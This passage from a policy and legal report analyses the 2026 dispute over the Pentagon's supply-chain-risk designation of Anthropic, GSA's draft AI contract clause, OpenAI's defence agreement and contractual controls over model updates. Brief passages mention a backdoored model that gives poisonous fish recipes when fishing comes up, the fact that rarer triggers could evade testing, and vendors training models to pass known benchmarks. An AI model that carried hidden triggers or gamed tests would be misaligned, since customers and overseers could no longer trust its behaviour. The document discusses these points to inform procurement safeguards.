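| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The department won, by two votes to one |

#### The California judgment

Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found no basis for inferring from Anthropic's stubbornness that it would sabotage its own model.

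She also found serious faults in the procedure. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth told six congressional committees that no such measures were reasonably available, but did not discuss any. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

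The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael was still close to a deal after the designation, and the government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

Some of these facts are more persuasive than others. An army can badly need a product while distrusting its maker, and it might respond by compelling the maker to drop its conditions. Michael's email is harder to explain, because a newly signed contract would not have reassured him if he had believed that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its next model.

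#### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers. Katsas gave three reasons in his summary: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had already blocked some government work, and the questions about the overseas operation had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

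None of these reasons depends on Anthropic having wished the military harm. A company that shapes each version of its model in good faith and publishes its reasons can still present a covered risk. Anthropic objects to this in its request for a rehearing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.

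The wording of section 4713 gives the majority real support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and "manipulate" is a milder word than "subvert". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and readers normally take a general word in that position to mean more things of the same kind. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate choice about how a product works, any vendor that installs a filter is manipulating its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's account of the threat was available and supported a different reading.

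The statute contains other limits, which a defender of the ruling could cite. The head of the agency must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But these limits have little effect if courts accept the finding without asking what else the agency considered.

The majority may also have thought that wrongly excluding a company would do less harm than wrongly including one. In April the same judges refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI during an active conflict. Anthropic estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or even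 billions of dollars from cancelled contracts.

#### Speech or contract terms

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas wrote that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term "that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 fits this explanation, since he said he would designate the company only if it rejected the clause.

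Judge Lin also had Hegseth's announcement of the decision, in which he accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's written statement that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The government's lawyers told her that the danger of secret tampering existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which suggests that signing the clause would not have removed the danger.

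The refusal probably triggered the exclusion, while the public quarrel made the punishment harsher. A disagreement over one clause can explain why a customer stops buying a product, but it cannot explain an order that would have stopped an army boot manufacturer from using Claude for its accounts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713, so it did not have to justify the wider ban.

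The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the procedure was fair because the department told Anthropic of its decision promptly and then let the company contest it. Judge Lin thought Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the decision was made, because there was no urgency and the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access to Claude.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

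Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her main objection at the May hearing, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", and reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would have supported the majority and conflicts with her remarks in May, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

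Her colleagues were less interested in motive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the same hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply equally to the models of every company that might replace Anthropic.

Only one outside brief in the D.C. case supported the government. Briefs supporting Anthropic came from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians, among others. The number of briefs on each side is weak evidence of who is right on the law. The trade associations' account is more useful, as evidence of harm, because they told Judge Lin that their members had already seen contracts end and partnerships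 freeze.

Under the two judgments, Anthropic can work with civilian agencies but is excluded from the department's supply chain. Judge Lin never required the department to buy Claude. On October 13 the company asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its judges. It warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He notes that since 2018 the full court has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases.

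### When control of the next version reaches the current one

Both courts accepted that Anthropic decides how each version of Claude behaves when it leaves the company. Judge Lin stressed that this influence ends at delivery. For the D.C. Circuit's majority, it was enough that Anthropic's choices remain in the product. The copy in service contained those choices, but the department had tested it and knew from experience what it would do. A new version brings new choices and makes some of that experience obsolete. If the customer has no realistic way to refuse the new version, the vendor's power over that version becomes power over the customer's working system. The customer's ability to refuse depends on whether it can keep the old version, test the new one or go to another supplier.

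#### Keeping the old version

A static copy of Claude keeps working when Anthropic releases a new version, and the department did not dispute that it controls when a new version enters service. Hegseth relied on this when he allowed up to six months for the transition. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that it was strange to call a product a security risk and require its maker to keep supplying it. The government could reasonably reply that removing software from thousands of systems takes time, but that reply assumes the copies already running are safe enough to keep.

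The department's freedom to wait has limits. A cloud host may retire the old version, or a licence may expire. The old model also falls behind what rival armies are using, and contractors may stop writing software for it.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how long waiting makes sense. Suppose the old version costs the department $1 million in lost performance in the first month after a better one appears, $2 million in the second month, and so on. After *n* months the total loss, in millions of dollars, is

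n(n + 1) / 2.

If moving to another supplier costs $21 million, waiting six months costs the same as moving, because 6 × 7 / 2 = 21. The department should wait if it expects to settle the dispute within six months and otherwise start moving at once. Anthropic cannot use the next version to extract a concession worth more than about $21 million, because leaving would cost the department less. That limit would be higher if the move took many months, as the department's 180-day allowance suggests it might.

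#### Testing the new one

Testers can easily find a restriction that the vendor has declared. If the department worries that a new version will refuse to analyse lawfully intercepted messages, its testers can give it some to analyse. Anthropic's public red lines helped testers decide what to look for. A vendor that signed the "any lawful use" clause and said nothing about its training would give them fewer clues.

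Deliberate concealment is much harder to detect. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, a model that passed the standard questions went wrong when a user mentioned fishing. A vendor that wanted to hide a fault could choose a far rarer trigger. The government gave Judge Lin no evidence that the department's tests were inadequate, but this does not prove the tests would catch a determined saboteur.

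The government's position is strongest where testing can't establish how a model will behave, because the customer then has to rely on its judgement of the vendor. A company's refusal to help with certain missions gives the military some reason to wonder how its next model will behave on them. The refusal is a good reason to buy a different model for those missions, but it is weak evidence of a plan to deceive, because a company intending to sabotage its customer would have done better to accept the clause and keep quiet.

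#### Changing supplier

Anthropic would have had difficulty keeping the Pentagon dependent on Claude. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude.

Claude was more deeply embedded in contractors' products, some of which call the model directly. Even so, one of Anthropic's partners was able to switch to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

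Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The government argued that its ordinary powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Lin replied that contractors already cannot give subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has debarred or suspended. But the rule she cited exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, and a contractor could argue that Claude is one. The government's point was therefore stronger than she allowed, although Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. The department could also have specified in each contract which models it would accept.

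On this evidence, Anthropic could influence what the department might use next year but had very little control over what it was already using. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would apply better to a model on the vendor's own servers, because the customer would have no old copy to keep using.

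## Contract terms on safeguards and version changes

A customer that depends on a vendor for new versions can use a contract to limit what the vendor does. The contract can require a month's notice before a change or forbid the vendor to close the customer's account, even if the vendor could do either within a day. These terms offer little protection if nobody knows how to carry them out or if the other party cannot detect a breach. Both problems appear in the terms that the US government and its AI suppliers negotiated in 2026.

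### The civilian AI clause from March to October

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the US government buys commercial products. On March 6, 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, GSA issued a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman calls one provision "clearly written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic". The wording supports that reading, since it would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose", much as Hegseth demanded for military contracts in his January memorandum.

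Vendors objected, and GSA published a revision on June 17. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, quotes much of the new text in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use |
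| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the work defined in the contract or order |
| Refusals under vendor policy | Forbidden, but with no duty to retrain the model | Rule apparently removed |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Custom work, including fine-tuned models | Government owns it | Government owns it |
| Political neutrality | Contractor makes "commercial efforts" | Contractor must ensure it |
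| Planned changes | 30 days' notice of new suppliers and some other changes | 30 days' notice of any material change, including a new model |
| Cost of removing a system that fails the neutrality rules | Contractor pays if the agency terminates for cause | Contractor pays, up to a cap, if it fails to fix the fault after written notice |

Lawyers disagree about whether GSA kept the rule on refusals, shown in the third row. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists it among the provisions that GSA kept. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed it, which is probably correct. The rule was part of the March licence, which GSA rewrote, and the list of licence rights in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic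 Safeguarding of Data* does not include it.

By October 1 GSA had issued a version of the clause as a "deviation", which lets the agency use new contract terms before formal rule-making (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause was due to take effect on October 19 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A contractor therefore cannot rely on June's wording. Some of the companies and groups that had commented were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

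### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department of War on February 27, the day the department's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract and paraphrases others. A court would enforce the contract but might give little weight to a company's public explanation of it.

The quoted terms let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" but forbid using it to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". On March 2 the company published an added term that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources.

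The arrangements for running the models appear only in OpenAI's description. The company says its models run only in the cloud and that it operates and updates the safety filters itself, with "full discretion" over them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the department. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* also reports that the models are limited to cloud networks and that OpenAI plans to send engineers, but it relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

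Cloud delivery makes fully autonomous weapons less practical but does not rule them out. OpenAI argues that it does, because such weapons would need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its link, but a drone with a working connection could send images to a model in a distant data centre and receive a target in return.

The company also says that its contract preserves today's rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if the government later changes them. The quoted text supports this only in part. Its testing requirement cites the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but its ban depends on what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, without specifying a date. If the revised directive that the president ordered in June requires human control in fewer cases, the department could argue that the ban also covers fewer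 cases, unless an unpublished term prevents this.

### Who sets the safeguards

Under OpenAI's agreement, the vendor chooses the safeguards. GSA's clause gives the government some influence over safeguards through its "Unbiased AI Principles", which require a model to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. The June draft forbids contractors to introduce partisan judgements through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions or other settings. An agency could no longer object to refusals in general, but it could still object to one it considered ideological. Pullin and colleagues warn that a contractor could not defend itself by citing the model company's ordinary commercial practice.

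The government may test a model against these principles at any time, with its own benchmarks, and can keep the benchmarks secret until it relies on them to act against the contractor. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT, a trade group for small software companies, acknowledges that secrecy makes sense because developers might train their models to pass a known test. But the group fears that a new administration, or an official annoyed by a negotiation, could change the standard without telling anyone. It cites the Anthropic dispute as a reason to take that risk seriously.

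ACT asks for a general description of the tests when the parties sign. That would be a fair compromise, since an agency can describe what it measures without revealing the questions. Without that description, a cautious vendor might train its next model to avoid offending whoever is in office, which would give the government influence over training that the contract doesn't openly grant.

Contractors cannot guarantee compliance with a duty to "ensure" truthfulness because, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement points out, no current language model can guarantee that every answer is true. Many government contractors also use another company's model and cannot retrain it. They can correct their own instructions and reference documents, but the clause would also hold them responsible for errors that come from the model itself.

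### Who may adjust them

The March draft prohibited refusals based on a vendor's "discretionary policies" but added that this did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". Consider a public health agency that asks a model how a dangerous virus might spread through a city and gets a refusal. The effect of the clause would depend on the cause:

- If the vendor's usage policy bans the topic, the clause overrides the policy and the agency may ask the question.
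- If a separate filter blocked the request, the vendor has to adjust the filter for that agency, perhaps in an afternoon.
- If the vendor trained the model to avoid the topic, the refusal remains. The vendor does not have to change the weights, and nothing else in the clause explains how to obtain an answer.

The agency's staff might see the same apology in all three cases. On a hosted service, they would need the vendor's help to find out whether a filter or the model had produced it. They could then try rewording the question or the standing instructions, which sometimes works. If that failed, the agency would have to use another model or pay for a specially trained version, which might make more mistakes on other subjects, as EdgeRunner AI's altered models did.

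GSA had good reasons for the exception. Few vendors would retrain a large model for one customer, and an agency that had already tested the model would have to test it again after retraining. But the exception left out the kind of safeguard that is hardest for a customer to remove. An agency that needs answers about viruses would get more from a contract that lists sample questions, requires the vendor to show before the award that its model answers them, and lets the agency leave without penalty if a later version stops answering them.

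The March draft allowed the parties to revise the licence for each order, including the rule on refusals, so vendors could have negotiated an exception. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June version instead required written authorisation from the government's contracting officer. Restoring a safeguard would have been legally easier for a vendor under the March draft, although the vendor would have started from a worse position.

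OpenAI's published terms give the department no right to order a change to the filters. They also leave open what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. The department could cite its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could reply that the same sentence requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The filter would keep blocking the request until they settled the dispute, because OpenAI runs it. The engineers OpenAI has placed with the department may resolve such problems quickly, but they work for OpenAI.

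### Who learns of a new version

Under the June draft, a contractor had to give 30 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing a model. If it found that a change had weakened safeguards, increased bias or made answers less accurate, it had to report this within seven days. Emergency changes required immediate notice. Letson and colleagues add that each notice had to describe how the contractor had evaluated the change and what the agency could do to reverse it.

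The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem. If a contractor changes a model on March 1 and notices on March 21 that it has become less accurate, it can meet the deadline by warning the agency on March 28, when the agency has already relied on the worse model for 27 days. The deadline encourages prompt reporting but may discourage contractors from looking for problems. The government's right to run its own tests partly corrects for that.

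Notice helps more if the customer can try the new version before losing the old one. The March draft asked contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to offer both at once, for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. It did not define "major" or "minor", so the time an agency had for testing might have depended on how the vendor numbered its versions. An agency whose acceptance tests took six weeks would have lost the old version before finishing them, and it had no right to keep that version if the new one failed. Zava (2026) writes in the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the adopted clause also combines notice with access to the successor and tests by the buyer, and recommends the same structure to private companies.

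#### Which changes count

The June definition of a material change covered any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. That is broad enough to include CrowdStrike's faulty data file or a rewritten instruction to a chatbot. ACT objects that almost any software change could affect security, and that contractors would have to report hundreds or thousands of changes a day to an official who does not know the system. It wants contractors to report only changes they judge "likely" to have such an effect.

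The objection is sound, but the remedy would fail when a vendor misjudges the effect of a change. OpenAI mistakenly believed that its flattering version of GPT-4o was a subtle change, and under ACT's test that belief could have excused it from giving notice. GSA could avoid both problems by requiring notice of every change to the weights, standing instructions or filters, regardless of the effect the vendor expects, and exempting routine work such as adding servers.

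#### Whether the contractor knows

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explains that a contractor using another company's model may hear of a change only if the model's developer publishes release notes. It asks GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover. That would protect the contractor from blame for changes it couldn't reasonably have discovered, but the agency still wouldn't hear about them.

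GSA's June solution was to make contractors pass the relevant duties down to the developer, the cloud host and other suppliers, or get written confirmation that those suppliers comply. The coalition responds that the large model companies do not negotiate their standard terms with individual contractors. Its most useful suggestion is that GSA negotiate with those companies itself and publish a list of the ones that accept. Because GSA buys for much of the federal government, it might be able to make a leading AI company send advance notices, which a small integrator cannot do.

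PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duty to pass on terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a government contractor uses its model. It also cannot change the contractor's copy, so the contractor should give notice when it installs a newer version. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among those worried that the clause might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

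### Who may suspend the service

Both drafts let the government suspend use of a system until the contractor fixed its performance. Any customer can stop sending requests, so this right probably matters mainly because the contractor cannot treat the pause as a breach.

The vendor's position was weaker under the March draft. The draft's licence was irrevocable for the length of the contract and covered every lawful purpose, so a vendor would probably have broken the contract if it closed an agency's account over a lawful use that the vendor had forbidden. A vendor could not have enforced a ban on mass surveillance, as Microsoft did against an Israeli intelligence unit, where the surveillance was lawful. The draft also gave vendors no express right to act in an emergency, such as an attacker taking over an agency's account.

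The June version of the clause kept the licence irrevocable but limited it to the work described in the contract. If an agency bought a model to summarise benefit claims and then used it to track protesters, the vendor could argue that the licence did not cover the second use. The description of the work therefore limits use much as a usage policy does elsewhere. But if the order called for tracking protesters, the clause would still override the vendor's policy against it, so a vendor with firm limits has to check the order for such uses before accepting it.

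OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the department violated the terms. Because OpenAI runs the models, it could enforce that decision immediately, but its legal right to do so is less certain. If the agreement includes the Pentagon's standard disputes clause, OpenAI would have to keep working while the two sides argued about whether a violation had occurred.

### What happens when the contract ends

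Under both drafts, a contractor whose contract an agency terminated for breaking the neutrality rules had to pay the reasonable cost of removing its system. In June GSA added a cap but left the percentage blank for the contracting officer to fill in. On a $10 million contract, a 5 percent cap would limit the bill to $500,000 and a 50 percent cap to $5 million, so a small company would want to know the percentage before bidding. The contractor had to receive written notice and a chance to fix the fault, but ACT points out that the draft set no minimum time. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggests 30 or 60 days.

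The agency's main risk is losing what it paid for. For example, it might have a vendor fine-tune a model on ten years of benefit claims. Both drafts make the government the owner of the customised model and require the vendor to delete its copies when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise. If the model ran only on the vendor's servers and nobody had arranged a transfer, this deletion would leave the agency without the model.

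The June version of the clause reduced this danger by requiring tools for moving custom work to another service. It also stated that contractors need not disclose model weights. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes that protection as an exception to the duty to supply documents. It may therefore not excuse a vendor from handing over a fine-tuned model that the government owns. A vendor would surely argue that it does, so an agency would do better to ask for a separate adapter.

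The duty to delete also conflicts with the June draft's requirement that contractors preserve records for at least 90 days after a security incident. If an incident occurred 30 days before the contract ended, a contractor would have to delete some of those records 60 days too early. Backups are another problem, because cloud companies keep them on fixed schedules that a contractor may be unable to shorten. An agency can solve both problems by giving written permission to keep the records, if someone requests it before the contract's last day.

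### Limits on use that a vendor cannot check

The narrower licence in the June draft limited government use, but other parts of the draft made that limit hard for vendors to enforce. The draft required contractors to install automated controls that kept their staff from seeing government data in normal operation, and "government data" included the requests and the model's answers. ACT complains that a company could not tell whether an agency had exceeded its licence, and asks for a limited, secure right to inspect data to check. Agencies have good reason to resist, since a vendor's employees could then read tax files or criminal investigations to look for breaches that probably did not occur.

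Anthropic's limits on military use had the same weakness. An unmonitored limit still has some value, because most officials follow the contracts their agencies sign, and an officer who receives an improper order can cite the contract when refusing it. If a journalist or an inspector later exposes a violation, the vendor has legal grounds to act. But a usage policy gives little protection against an agency that intends to break it in secret.

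OpenAI runs filters that examine requests as they arrive, which it says lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. This gives it far more information than Anthropic had, but it means the military must let a vendor's system inspect its requests. The filters work best when the request itself reveals the breach. However, the ban on surveillance covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" monitoring of Americans, and a filter cannot detect intent. An analyst tracking a foreign spy and one tracking an American journalist could submit the same request to find patterns in a list of phone locations.

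One of OpenAI's limits avoids this difficulty. The company says the department has affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency will not use its services without a new agreement. OpenAI can enforce most of this limit by controlling who gets an account. It would need to investigate further only if another part of the department passed the answers to those agencies.

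## Ways to divide control between vendor and customer

A limit on a party's power works best when that party cannot break it alone, as with OpenAI's control over accounts. Each of the six arrangements below backs a contract term with a practical safeguard, such as a second signature, a saved file or a cable the customer can unplug.

### Updates that need both parties' approval

Under joint approval, neither side can put a new version into service alone. The vendor tests the version, signs it and sends it with a description of the changes. The customer tests it on a separate system and adds its own signature if the results are good enough. The deployed machines reject any file that lacks either signature. New versions of Claude reached the US military in roughly this way.

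The customer's tests catch the most additional faulty updates when they differ from the vendor's. Suppose the vendor's tests miss 20 percent of faulty updates and the customer's miss 30 percent. If the two sets of tests fail independently, only 6 percent of faulty updates get past both (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). If the customer just reruns the vendor's tests, 20 percent still get past. A utility should therefore test an alarm model on alarms recorded on the utility's own systems.

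The main drawback of requiring both the vendor and the utility to approve updates is that either can delay an urgent repair. The two can approve routine changes in advance, as the makers of medical devices do, and set a deadline for the utility's answer. If the utility misses the deadline, the vendor should be able to go to a named senior manager but not to install the update without approval, because the utility would then lose its veto whenever it was too busy to answer in time.

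The parties also have to agree on what counts as a change. A North American grid standard, CIP-010, has utilities check certain systems against a recorded baseline. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can update a model without altering that baseline. A utility could therefore follow the standard and still miss the update. The consultancy would reopen approval whenever a tool gets a new model version, wider permissions or another data source, or when someone removes a step that requires human approval. Permissions deserve particular attention because a tool that can clear alarms is far more dangerous than one that can only read them.

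Customers also change AI systems after deployment. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* gives the example of an employee who connects an approved tool to a new data source without filing a request. A joint approval rule limited to the vendor's files would not apply to this change.

### A saved copy of the last accepted version

When the customer accepts a version, it can store a complete copy, including the weights, standing instructions, filters, settings and connected data. It can also obtain a contractual right to run that copy for a fixed time after the vendor withdraws the version. The customer then practises restoring the copy, because an untested backup may not work.

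CISA advises infrastructure operators to record a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For example, a utility could test its alarm model each week on 100 serious faults from past years. If the model ranked more than two as trivial, the staff would restore the saved version. If that version also failed, they would work from the raw alarm list.

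The customer's right to run its copy has to last at least as long as it takes to replace the system. If a utility needs nine months to choose a supplier, three to install the new system and three to test it, a one-year right would leave it without a licensed system for the last three months. The Pentagon depended on its existing copies of Claude in this way when it allowed six months to remove them.

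Storing an old version of the software costs little, but its known weaknesses accumulate, and each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another one to steal. A vendor may reasonably ask the customer to guard the copy and accept responsibility for defects that a later version has fixed. A vendor that hosts the model will rarely hand over a copy, but it can promise to keep the old version running on its own servers. This protects the customer against a faulty update, though the customer still depends on the vendor to keep its promise.

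In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French company, to supply models that run on French infrastructure under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency. This form of delivery suits saved copies. The published terms cover who may use the models and where they run, but not how long the forces may keep a version that Mistral no longer supports. That omission matters little for some models, because Mistral has released their weights under licences that let anyone keep using them. Choosing a French supplier also removes the risk that a foreign government will order the vendor to stop, although the forces still depend on Mistral for new versions of its closed models.

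### Code or weights in escrow

A vendor that will not give the customer its source code or weights may agree to deposit them with a neutral company, called an escrow agent. The contract lists the events that allow release, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or the end of support. When the customer reports one of these events, the agent hands over the deposit unless the vendor objects within a fixed time. The customer may use the deposit only to maintain its own system. California law requires makers of voting systems to place their source code in escrow before counties can use the systems.

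Weights alone are of little use to most customers. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. That would fill five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the customer would need more processors to answer requests. The customer would also need engineers who can run the model and tests that show whether it is working properly. A utility that had always used the vendor's servers might still be unable to use the model to rank alarms months after receiving the weights.

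The deposit should therefore contain much more than weights. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) lists what a new company would need to take over a military system, including descriptions of its architecture and interfaces, an inventory of its software, test procedures and operating manuals. The best way to check the deposit is a yearly drill in which outside engineers run it on the customer's hardware and compare its answers with those of the working system. The drill also shows whether the vendor has kept the deposit up to date, though it may cost far more than the escrow agent's fee.

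Release from escrow can also fail. A bankruptcy is easy to verify, but a vendor accused of "inadequate support" will probably object, and the agent will wait for an arbitrator to decide. If the customer is an allied army, the vendor's home government could also block release, because an order that stops the vendor from exporting a model could bind an escrow agent in the same country. The army could insist on an agent in its own country, but the vendor might then need an export licence to make the deposit.

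### Vendor connections that the operator can watch and cut

A vendor often needs remote access to find a fault. The operator can open a connection for an agreed period, monitor its traffic and close it when the work is done. Some of these controls are now mandatory on the North American grid, even for less critical facilities.

The grid standards class a facility's computer systems as high, medium or low impact. According to FERC, the US energy regulator, low-impact facilities are generally those that would pose a lower risk to the grid if someone compromised them. Since April 1, 2026, a standard called CIP-003-9 has required their operators to control vendors' remote access. Folkerth, in *The Lighthouse*, explains the three abilities an operator must have:

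- It must be able to determine when a vendor has remote access.
- It must be able to disable that access, which means ending current sessions and blocking future ones.
- It must be able to detect known or suspected malicious traffic on the connection.

The standard does not define "vendor", and Folkerth advises operators to count outside workers as vendors unless the company screens, trains and equips them like its own staff. He also recommends looking for wireless links, which are easy to install and hard to detect. An operator that monitored only its wired connections could miss a cellular radio like those experts reportedly found in Chinese inverters.

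FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) notes that most of the grid's cyber systems are low-impact, but that a coordinated attack on many of them could do much greater harm than an attack on one. The order approves a stricter standard that requires operators to verify the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit and look for malicious traffic on all outside connections, not only those of vendors.

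NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) gives operators 36 months to comply because some will have to hire staff, buy technology or redesign their networks. FERC estimates the cost at about $8.3 million a year for 1,673 organisations, or roughly $5,000 each, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Bolsters Cyber Defenses for Low-Impact Power Grids*. That can hardly cover new staff or a redesigned network, so many operators will probably spend much more.

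Two members of the public told FERC that the new standard was incomplete. One, Tammer Haddad, objected to its "detection-only approach", arguing that attackers can stay in a network if nobody has to respond. FERC declined to add a duty to respond, partly because operators of low-impact systems must already have plans for handling cyber incidents. Haddad's concern is still reasonable, since an operator can own a switch that cuts off the vendor but have nobody on the night shift with authority to use it. Companies also struggle with simpler tasks, such as removing a dismissed worker's access within the required 24 hours. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, describes many violations of this rule in *Enforcement Explained*.

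An operator that looks only at its own connections can also miss how much an outside company controls. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises a report in which FERC's staff found outside companies controlling several operators' generators from one place. Each operator had rated its own systems low impact, although together they met the criteria for medium impact. Any of the operators could cut its own link, but none of their ratings reflected the total generation the outside company controlled.

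For AI, CISA prefers to avoid a standing connection into the control network. Instead, the operator sends out only the data the model needs, if possible through equipment that passes data in one direction. An alarm model could then receive copies of the alarms and show its rankings on a separate screen. An attacker who took over the model could mislead the supervisor but could not reach the circuit breakers. This protection slows repairs because the vendor's engineers cannot log in to examine a fault. Controlling the connection also does not give the operator control over a hosted model.

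### Interchangeable parts and a second supplier

A customer has less to fear from a vendor's refusal if it can replace the vendor quickly. To prepare, the customer defines how the model exchanges data with the rest of the system, keeps its own data in a format that other products can read, and tests a second model on the same tasks. It then switches to the second model from time to time so that staff know how.

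In November 2025 Hegseth announced that contractors would have to keep "at least two qualified sources for critical program content". Bright and colleagues recommend tools that make it easier to use more than one source for AI, such as containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs, and ONNX, an open file format for models. Their best military example is the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of exercises in which vendor-neutral software passed data between different companies' systems.

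The exercises are good evidence that the Pentagon can make its data independent of one vendor, but they do not show that it can replace one AI model with another without loss. A container lets the customer move the same model to another company's computers. A different model will give different answers to the same instructions, so someone has to rewrite and retest the instructions. Bright and colleagues acknowledge that staff also learn a model's quirks and may not trust its replacement.

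These costs can keep a customer with an expensive supplier. The US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's equivalent would have cost, because it expected switching to cost more than that. A customer that keeps a second supplier ready pays part of the switching cost in advance, through extra licences, tests and training. It should also check that the two suppliers are independent, since two alarm tools built on the same model could fail together.

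### A duty to keep performing during a dispute

The standard disputes clause in US federal contracts requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" while a claim is in dispute. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, decides the claim first. The contractor must comply with that decision while it appeals, and if it stops work, it will probably be in serious breach. Trope explains that the Pentagon must include this clause in contracts under its standard procurement rules.

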